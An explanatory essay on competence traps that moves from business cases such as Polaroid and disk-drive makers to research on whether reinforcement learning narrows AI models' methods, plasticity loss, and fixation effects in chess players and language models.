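Lack of skill accounts for part of this failure. Polaroid never learned to manufacture electronics cheaply, develop products quickly or sell digital equipment. But it had the money to learn, and its managers saw no reason to spend it that way. The newcomers looked at the same market and wanted to sell cameras, which suggests that the executives' long success with film made the difference. (The newcomers also worked in digital imaging, so they had their own reasons to favour it.)

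It is much less clear that different beliefs would have saved Polaroid. *The Polaroid (not quite defunct)*, a news report from before the bankruptcy, describes a year in which the company outsold its competitors in digital cameras and made a slim profit on them. Analysts thought no other company was making money on digital cameras, so executives had some reason to doubt the profits in hardware.

Their worse mistake was to assume that people would keep wanting prints. *Polaroid into digital* describes a leaflet that the company gave its shareholders in 1991. The leaflet correctly predicted that businesses would turn their pictures into computer files, but the picture in its diagram still started as a Polaroid print that someone had to scan.

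A single case can also have other explanations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Escaping the Identity Trap* argues that a firm's identity can limit its ability to change, and links Polaroid's identity to instant film. A manager who thinks film is the most profitable business and one who thinks Polaroid is a film company will make many of the same decisions, so it is hard to tell from the company's history which belief was responsible.

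### Disk drives and the pull of existing customers

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School put more of the blame on a firm's best customers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes how leading makers of computer disk drives repeatedly lost their lead as drives shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25 and 3.5. They were very good at improving the drives they already sold, even when this took difficult new technology. They were slow to sell smaller drives, although these used mostly familiar parts, because the new drives stored less than their customers needed and cost more per megabyte. The people who did want the smaller drives were building smaller computers.

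Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to makers of desktop computers, who weren't interested because they wanted more storage, so Seagate's managers shelved the project. A new firm, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. The small drives then improved until they suited desktops as well. Christensen calls this pattern disruptive innovation.

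Kim's *Why Successful Companies Fail* compares Christensen's explanation with one based on learning. Christensen argues that managers fail because they sensibly invest in what their most profitable customers want, while Kim argues that years of refinement have made their routines too specialized to adapt. Christensen therefore recommends setting up a separate unit with its own customers, and Kim recommends keeping some spare capacity for learning new things.

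An even simpler reason for delay is that a new product takes sales from the old one. Suppose an incumbent's old drive will bring in 60 in total future profit. Developing a new drive costs 35, and selling it would bring in 50 but cut the profit from the old drive to 30. A newcomer would gain 50 for 35, so it should go ahead. The incumbent would end up with 50 + 30 − 35 = 45, less than the 60 it would get by doing nothing. If a newcomer is about to launch the drive, however, doing nothing leaves the incumbent with only 30, so it should launch first, provided that this keeps the newcomer out.

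The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated the size of these effects in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), using data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He fitted a model in which each firm anticipates its rivals' decisions, then removed one motive at a time to see how firms would have behaved. The loss of sales from existing products explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents were slower to innovate even though they had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move before their rivals.

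So an incumbent can be slow without making a mistake. In the example, it earns 60 by waiting, or 30 if a newcomer arrives, while the newcomer makes only 15 after its costs. Its past success makes it slower but leaves it better off, so it isn't trapped. But Igami's model assumes that firms choose well, so his estimate shows how much of the gap good choices can explain and doesn't rule out that some managers were wrong.

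Seagate is also a poor example of a doomed incumbent. It started selling 3.5-inch drives a few years late, but it bought Conner in 1996 and is still one of the world's largest disk drive makers.

Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor applied the theory to many other industries. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh took 77 cases from their books and asked about 80 experts whether each case fitted the theory's four main elements. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), a post by the economist Joshua Gans, gives the counts:

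| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of the disruption | 48 |

*Deflating Disruption Theory*, from the Tuck School of Business, found that only 9% of the cases, or about seven, matched disruption theory. If the theory's four conditions were unrelated, four or five cases would meet all of them by chance. Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the good matches. In other cases, the experts pointed to other causes, such as legacy costs, many competitors, changing economies of scale and shifts in society.

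A competence trap doesn't require products to exceed customers' needs, so the low count for that element isn't evidence against it. The more relevant count is of incumbents that could have responded and didn't, which was 47 cases, or 61% of the sample. In the other 30, the incumbents either couldn't respond or did respond, neither of which is a competence trap. Christensen and Raynor had picked all these cases as examples of disruption, and *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the research, acknowledges that a sample like this favours the theory.

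### Does success cause persistence?

Case studies usually begin with a firm that failed. A better test is whether the most successful firms in a whole industry adapt least when its rules suddenly change. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) examined two such changes, the US government's deregulation of airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Earlier studies had found that success goes with persistence among furniture and software firms, semiconductor makers, radio stations and 450 Californian hospitals, but they hadn't looked at what happens after one abrupt change.

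They studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies, comparing each firm's return on sales with the industry median over the five years before deregulation. They also tracked seven measures of each firm's strategy, such as marketing expenses per mile for an airline or the average length of haul for a trucking company. A firm counted as persistent if these measures varied little over the five years after deregulation. The analysis controlled for the firm's size, the diversity of its markets and any change of chief executive.

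Firms that had performed better were more persistent. Each additional standard deviation of past performance was associated with 0.83 standard deviations more persistence among airlines and 0.24 among trucking companies. More persistent firms also saw larger drops in performance afterwards, with coefficients of −0.82 for airlines and −0.13 for trucking companies, though the trucking result was only borderline statistically significant.

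The link between persistence and falling performance has a problem. Firms with unusually good results tend to fall back towards the average whatever they do, because part of their success was luck. Since the successful firms were also the persistent ones, persistence would seem harmful even if it had no effect. Audia and colleagues did not control for past performance when they estimated the harm, but their published correlations allow a rough check. Among trucking companies, persistence has a correlation of −0.12 with the change in performance. Holding past performance constant, the standardized coefficient is

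(−0.12 + 0.44 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) ≈ −0.01

where −0.44 is the correlation between past performance and the change, and 0.25 the correlation between past performance and persistence. The apparent harm almost vanishes. The same calculation for airlines gives −0.27, down from −0.39, which is a weak result with only 25 firms.

Their measure of persistence is also imperfect. An airline that adopted a completely new strategy in the first year after deregulation and then kept it would count as persistent, because its figures would vary little afterward.

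Audia and colleagues then ran an experiment, which avoids some of these problems. They had 168 university students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, aiming to raise its market share from 7% to 25%. In the first eight rounds, the best strategy included rapidly increasing advertising and sales staff. Then the simulated government deregulated the market and growth slowed. Price cuts and alliances with other companies now worked best, while more advertising and sales staff mostly reduced profits. The researchers randomly assigned which students got detailed advice at the start on what would work in the early rounds, and this advice produced high, moderate or low success.

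More successful students persisted more with the old strategy (coefficient 0.40), and students who persisted more had larger falls in profits (coefficient −0.74). Most students noticed that the rules had changed, but noticing did not predict whether they changed their strategy. More successful students were also more satisfied, more confident in the old strategy and in their own ability, and made fewer requests for information from executives who had criticized them before. When the analysis included these factors, the direct effect of success fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

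Successful students also set themselves higher targets, and students with higher targets persisted more. This is evidence against the idea that rising aspirations can get an agent out of a competency trap. A higher target makes a learner try harder, but if it still trusts its old method, it may put the extra effort into that method.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of success from the effect of instruction, because the advice that made some students successful also taught them the strategy that would later fail. Its measure of persistence covered only one strategy, heavy advertising, so students who had never advertised much counted as low in persistence even if they never changed anything.

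Both studies also measure how far performance fell, and a successful firm can fall further than a mediocre one and still be ahead of it. There is fairly good evidence that success makes people keep their methods, but much weaker evidence that they would have ended up better off with less success.

### When incumbents survive

Macher and Richman (2004) report that entrants win most contests over radical and architectural innovation, despite the resources and experience of established firms. How far this applies to successful firms in general depends on which contests researchers choose. Kim's examples include IBM, Polaroid, Compaq, Myspace, Sears and Silicon Valley Bank, all of which collapsed, declined or nearly failed. Kim finds that they share early success, an outside shock and rigid habits. But plenty of thriving firms have had all three, so these examples can't show that success raised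 the risk of failure.

Some of the cases are also doubtful examples of competence traps. Silicon Valley Bank, which specialized in technology start-ups, failed in 2023 after rising interest rates lowered the value of its long-term bonds and its depositors withdrew their money. The specialization made the withdrawals worse, but a bank with no record of success could have bought the same bonds.

Kodak has become an even more popular example than Polaroid. The company built a digital camera in 1975. Yet most accounts blame inertia and say it underestimated the likelihood of technological change, as Vinokurova (2023) observes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*.

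Established firms can also survive a change that makes their technical skills obsolete. Mary Tripsas's *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997) follows the typesetting industry from 1886 to 1990. Complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from its technology, protected many incumbents when typesetting technology changed. For example, a printer who bought a new kind of machine still wanted the typefaces that the old manufacturer owned. Polaroid lacked this protection because people with digital cameras had no use for instant film. Whether past success helps a firm through a change therefore depends partly on which of its assets stay valuable.

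A firm can also be right to stay out of a new field that later booms, just as a learner can be right to skip a method that was unlikely to improve. If the firm then goes out of business, its owners can still invest their profits in a newcomer. An agent that needs the new field to reach its own goal doesn't have that option, though it may be able to pay someone else to do the work.

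## Does training on success narrow an AI model?

Developers often train an AI model by rewarding its successes, and a learner that repeats what has worked can fall into a competency trap. This could happen even though a model has no old customers or long-serving engineers to hold it back. Rewarding success might make the model use fewer of the methods it knows, and long training of any kind might damage its ability to learn new ones.

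### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at each problem with one another. The "advantage" of an attempt is

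*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *r* is its reward, *m* the average reward in the group and *s* the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem from the reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model most needs to learn from these problems. The model also learns nothing when all eight are right. A problem that the model solves 30% of the time produces at least one success in 94% of groups, while a problem that it solves 1% of the time does so in about 8%. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly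 often.

Training on success can narrow a model's methods in the same way. Suppose a model answers a question by reasoning in words in 90% of its attempts and by writing a short program in the other 10%. Reasoning in words gives the right answer 40% of the time. Programs give it 30% of the time, because the model has had little practice at writing them, but practice could raise this to 90%. Programs do worse than the average attempt, so training makes them rarer, and the model falls into the competency trap because it never gets the practice that would make programs its better method.

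If the programs were already right 70% of the time, training would tend to make them more common. But 43% of groups of eight would contain no program, so those groups would provide no evidence that programs work. If programs fell to 1% of attempts, 92% of groups would contain none. A good method can therefore remain rare for a long time, especially if training on other problems keeps making it less common.

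### One attempt or many

To find out whether training has narrowed a model, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easy one in 50% of its attempts and the hard one in 2%. After training, it solves the easy one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the hard one.

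| Average over both problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better if it gets one attempt and much worse if it gets 256.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. Training expands capability if the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't have solved before with any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if the model could already solve the problem but now does so more reliably. Researchers use a fixed number of attempts, such as 256, because nobody can make unlimited attempts and because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce almost any answer.

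A high pass@256 can also include lucky guesses. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who made 256 random guesses at each problem would get about 23% of the problems right. A model that varies its answers more will get more problems right by luck, so some of the coverage that training removes may never have been real ability.

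### How training can shrink coverage

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four other sets. First-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but after about 300 training steps pass@256 fell below that of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and kept falling.

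They explain this by how a lesson from one problem affects the others. After a small training step on one solution, the change in the log-probability of a solution to a different problem is approximately

learning rate × similarity × advantage

The similarity term compares the parameter changes that would make each solution more likely. When these changes are similar, rewarding one solution also makes the other more likely. Opposite changes make it less likely, which Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference.

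The researchers had the base model write four answers to each training problem, then tracked the probability of the correct ones as training went on. That probability kept falling. Most of the reward came from problems the base model already solved well, and learning from them made rare solutions to harder problems less likely. The two usual safeguards, which limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from the base model overall, did little to prevent this.

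In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in words or in code. Words worked better on the training problems, while code worked better on Minerva, one of the test sets. Training made the models use words more on both sets, and they did worse on the Minerva problems they had been solving with code.

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains the model only on problems where its most likely answer is wrong. It also penalizes the model for losing the base model's answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

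| Test set and training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Math500, base model | 59.7% | 96.0% |
| Math500, ordinary GRPO | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| Math500, SELF | 79.8% | 97.8% |
| Minerva, base model | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| Minerva, ordinary GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| Minerva, SELF | 30.4% | 71.7% |

SELF keeps nearly all of the first-attempt gain and also widens coverage. Ordinary training doesn't always shrink coverage either, since on the 2024 AIME problems ordinary training raised the same model's success over many attempts from 81.8% to 84.8%.

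Because SELF changes two things at once, its results can't show that rewarding easy successes caused the damage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They grouped problems by how many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's eight attempts succeeded, then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder tests, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Their version of RLVR gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with other attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn from a problem even when every attempt fails.

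If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, that suggests a success rate of about one in eight, which already makes pass@256 almost 1. More training on such a problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions more alike. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. In an ordinary run of 20 passes through the training problems, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two hard test sets from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

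This is close to the experiment that would identify a competence trap, because the copies start out the same and differ in which successes they learn from. Practising its successes makes the model worse at solving as many problems as possible in 256 attempts, but usually better at being right the first time. Coverage matters most when an agent can easily check its work and try again, as in mathematics, and reliability when it gets only one chance.

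### When training widens what a model can solve

A model can gain new abilities even as its total coverage falls. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. They then designed a training method that gives most weight to problems with no successes. Models trained this way equalled or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four test sets. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The method slightly lowered first-attempt accuracy on most tests, and they tried it only on models of about 7 billion parameters.

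Another way to help a model past a problem it always fails is to show it how somebody else would start. Cai and colleagues took 20 problems at or just beyond a model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is evidence that a model can get out of the trap with a small amount of outside help, but not that it can do so alone, because the teacher supplied ideas that the model's own attempts had not.

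The best evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods without a teacher comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They invented a small language with 20 symbols and rules for replacing one string with another. For example, "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". They trained a network from scratch on chains of single replacements. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to one symbol, and rewarded it only for ending with the right symbol in the right format. They also limited the length of its answers, so that it couldn't solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

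The network learned to combine steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which no single original rule allowed but which follows from two of them. These combined steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

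Learning from failures seems to have been essential. A comparison network that only copied successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled. It copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers, while reinforcement learning suppressed steps that were more common in failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, using puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. The trained model attempted 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. The model it started from rarely solved any of them within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification it had never seen or needed in training, and seven of its nine uses were correct.

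Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, the length limit made the problems hard, so the original models might have solved many of them with more space. Second, the trick depended on earlier training, because reinforcement learning assembled new methods from parts the network already had. Networks that had seen few chains of consecutive reductions never reliably learned to combine reductions, even when they had seen as many in total.

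Some agents also seem to gain new abilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. In *PRISM* (2026), a model got steadily better during training at programming problems it had failed sixteen times. Sixteen attempts is a weak test of whether an ability is new, though, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all sixteen.

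Studies of released models are less encouraging. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 such models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the length limit or from being right more often once finished. Newly solved problems, which the earlier model had got wrong in all eight attempts, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, after subtracting the problems that only the earlier model solved. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

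Other recent results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training did add some modest real gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovered 90.5% of the improvement by letting the trained model choose about 4% of the words and word pieces and the base model choose the rest. The trained model also began its answers in far fewer ways, with 3.2 different openings in 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 for the base model. (Two answers with the same first sentence can still use different methods.)

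*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and a trained version that solved 19. The practitioners cancelled a planned longer run because of this result. That may have been sensible, since computing time is expensive, but the new methods that Abdulsalam and colleagues reported took thousands of rounds to appear. A developer who judges long training by a short trial could make the same mistake as the learner who gives up on a new method after its first poor result.

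Ordinary RLVR therefore narrows many small and medium-sized models, at least over many attempts. But changing which problems the models learn from can prevent much of this, so the narrowing isn't an inevitable result of learning from reward.

### Losing the ability to learn

A model that has stopped using a method might learn it again with more training. Plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn new material after long training, would make this harder. It differs from forgetting, in which a model might lose its French while learning Japanese. A model with plasticity loss might still know French but need more text than before to learn Vietnamese.

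Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding the table that turns words into numbers), to predict text in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, one language at a time. They used 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model was never trained on Vietnamese.

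At first, the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually started to get worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for the one with 83 million. The changes were small. The largest model's score had improved by a little more than 1.5% before its decline.

The start of the decline roughly followed the formula

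*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*⁰·⁸³

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of 5-billion-token turns. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits an earlier study, in which billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens and 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent problem at 2 trillion.

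Frontier models are much larger than those in the study. Developers seldom publish their sizes, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 3,200 times as large as the largest one tested. Extending the formula to that size puts the start of the decline at around 540 trillion tokens. An estimate that far outside the data is unreliable, but it suggests that small models trained on a great deal of text are at more risk than very large ones. The experiments also covered only text prediction, so they don't show how quickly long reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

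Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages was not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model declined more slowly on the mixture, taking 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated.

Plasticity loss comes from training, whether or not the training goes well, so it isn't a competence trap by itself. The smallest models in the study declined first, although they had the least capacity to learn the languages. Plasticity loss could still make a competence trap harder to escape if developers keep training a model because it is doing well.

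*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect, primacy bias, in which a network trained on one task does worse on a new task than a network that starts from random parameters. The early training has left the first network with ways of representing its data that don't suit the new task, and it fails to replace them.

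Resetting some or all of a network's parameters can restore its ability to learn, but performance may drop until it relearns what it lost. Gentler methods add random noise, pull the parameters back towards their starting values or reset only the units that have become inactive. These methods work in various smaller networks, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who list several of them, didn't test them on their language models. They also couldn't find a single cause of plasticity loss to target. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but the model with the worst plasticity loss showed no increase in inactive units during much of its decline.

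Lyle and colleagues try to restore learning without erasing anything. Parameters often grow during training, so each update changes them proportionally less. In a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its parameters, doubling them all cuts the effective learning rate of the simplest training method to a quarter. Lyle and colleagues shrink the parameters back to their original scale and temporarily raise the learning rate. This improved results in arithmetic, image recognition and reinforcement learning. The rate has to come down afterwards because large updates prevent the fine adjustments that good performance needs.

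A developer can also go back to a copy of the model from before the decline, though that copy won't have the later skills.

### Proofs that needed new ideas

If training on success confined models to familiar solutions, they should do poorly on problems that need unfamiliar ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science. The conjecture says, roughly, that in puzzles with many constraints, satisfying even a small share of them can be extremely hard (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the results, and the Unique Games proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

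Proofs of this kind often use a code, a highly redundant way of writing down an answer so that a few spot checks can test it. Several standard codes already existed, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said that the model's proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages and describes other surprises in the same release. One is a faster way to multiply matrices, which takes a completely different approach from earlier records. Another settles a question he helped pose in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most of his colleagues expected.

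An OpenAI model had already produced a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, which Quanta Magazine called innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant field. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a construction of non-sofic groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory.

These results rule out the strongest form of the narrowing claim, that AI models can only repeat solutions people already know. They are also much better evidence about frontier systems than results from small models doing school arithmetic. But they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the new ideas, because OpenAI hasn't released the model and outsiders can't compare it with an earlier copy. A less narrow version of the model might also have solved more.

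They also don't show how many attempts each proof took. A system that finds a proof in one attempt out of 10,000 has a pass@1 of 0.01%, but with 10,000 attempts it succeeds 63% of the time. When a computer can check the proofs, failed attempts waste only computing time. A narrowed model can therefore still make discoveries if it keeps some variety and gets enough attempts.

Published successes are also a selected sample. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium Prize problems. By early September, it had solved one, about the behaviour of fluids. Failures like these can reflect how long a model has had more than a permanent limit.

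It is hard to tell how new the underlying ideas are. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. The new code might combine familiar pieces, as Abdulsalam and colleagues' network combined its rules, but a combination that experts failed to find for decades is still a new method for practical purposes.

All these discoveries are in mathematics and closely related fields, where a model can fail thousands of times and still identify the one attempt that works. The trading system couldn't use that kind of trial and error to find a way to run a factory.

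## Do AI systems keep to familiar methods when the problem changes?

Training on success can reduce the number of methods a model uses, but even a model that still uses several can choose the wrong one when a new problem looks like an old one. Psychologists have studied this mistake in people since the 1940s, and researchers have recently adapted their tests for AI. A wrong answer to an altered problem is evidence of a trap only if practice or success made that error more likely.

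### Water jars and chess positions

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then fill A from it once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. After five problems of this kind, he gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but filling A and then filling C from it is much simpler, since 23 − 3 = 20. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008) that more than 80% of people missed the simpler method.

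Those people still got the right answer. Luchins then set a problem that only the simple method solves, such as measuring 25 units with jars that hold 28, 76 and 3. This time 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't done the five practice problems. This is a real trap, because practice made people worse at a problem that nearly everyone could otherwise solve.

Participants in the experiment had only five practice problems, so it can't show what years of success would do. Another study tested real experts by changing the rules of the card game bridge. Experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, but they still played better, so the result isn't evidence of a trap. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new domain, so the study can't show that experts are inflexible in their own. The bridge result is still relevant here because an agent that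 scales up its ambitions also moves to a new domain.

Their own experiment used only chess. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a famous pattern that young players learn, which took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out smothered mate but left the three-move win. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the second position.

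| Players | Average rating | Found the shorter win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | – | 0% |

All 34 strong players noticed the smothered mate first. With that mate there to distract them, the Masters found the shorter win about as often as Class B players, who are rated about 600 points lower, did without it. Twelve other experts looked at both solutions and guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, which badly underestimated the distraction's effect.

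Greater expertise reduced the fixation. All six Grandmasters found the shorter win, and none of the 11 Candidate Masters did. The researchers also gave some weaker players the first position, and they all missed the shorter win. So being worse at chess would not have helped players at any level. The harm came from knowing one common pattern, and a Candidate Master who had never learned it would probably have done better.

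Players may have missed the shorter win in large part because the familiar pattern ended their search early. Those who missed it gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, Candidate Masters needed two minutes on average to find the other win, even though they had just studied a nearly identical position. But more time might not have been enough. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) tracked expert players' eye movements and found that their first idea kept directing their attention to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives.

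### Earlier successes in a conversation

A language model receives the earlier conversation as text along with each new question. Researchers can therefore copy Luchins's design closely by asking the same model the same question with and without practice problems before it.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o, all now old, for a mental set, the tendency to keep to a familiar method. They used arithmetic problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which has a shortcut because 7 appears on both sides, and 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which doesn't. If the models had this tendency, practice on problems without the shortcut should have made them worse at problems with it. Instead, practice raised their accuracy on the shortcut problems in four of six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one.

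Haq and colleagues still see signs of a mental set, because models that reasoned step by step took three steps where one would do. But the models did this with or without the practice, so the practice can't be the cause. The study doesn't show a trap, though with only six problems of each kind it is too small to rule one out.

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It contains 1,050 questions that each follow a long conversation. In 350 of them, a method works repeatedly during the conversation but doesn't suit the final question. One example is a game of making 24 from four numbers. The solutions in the conversation use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the last set of numbers, 4, 1, 1 and 1, needs a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview found this answer when given the question alone, but not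 after the conversation.

Across those 350 questions, the full conversation lowered Gemini's average score from 71% to 44% and the open model Qwen3-30B's from 63% to 51%. The scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency. The extra text alone doesn't seem to cause such drops. Another part of the benchmark changes the task during the conversation, for instance from filling in a strict template to extracting one number. On a sample of these questions, Gemini scored 92% with no history, 94% with a harmless history and 31% with a misleading one.

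This looks like a trap, since the same model does better without its earlier successes, but a user can easily escape it by starting a new conversation. An instruction to watch for misleading memories also helped. With one memory system, it raised Gemini's overall score by 14.9 points, recovering nearly all of the loss. The benchmark is a stress test, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how much performance would fall in everyday use. Its designers wrote the conversations to mislead, and they kept questions on which a model recognized that the situation had changed and still failed.

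Success also may not be the cause of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, because its exact wording is in the transcript. Replacing the call with a description of the failure lowered the log-probability of repeating it by about 13.2, which makes repetition roughly 550,000 times less likely. Repeating a failure isn't a competence trap, but the same kind of copying could explain part of what Wang and colleagues found, since their models also had the old solutions in context. A researcher could separate the two explanations by labelling the old solutions as failures and checking whether the model still copies them.

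Fixation can also arise without any reward. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked GPT-4o for ten fitness products, one at a time, with its earlier ideas in view. The early ideas constrained the later ones, as they do in people. The effect was weaker when the model first listed short titles and then made them more different from one another.

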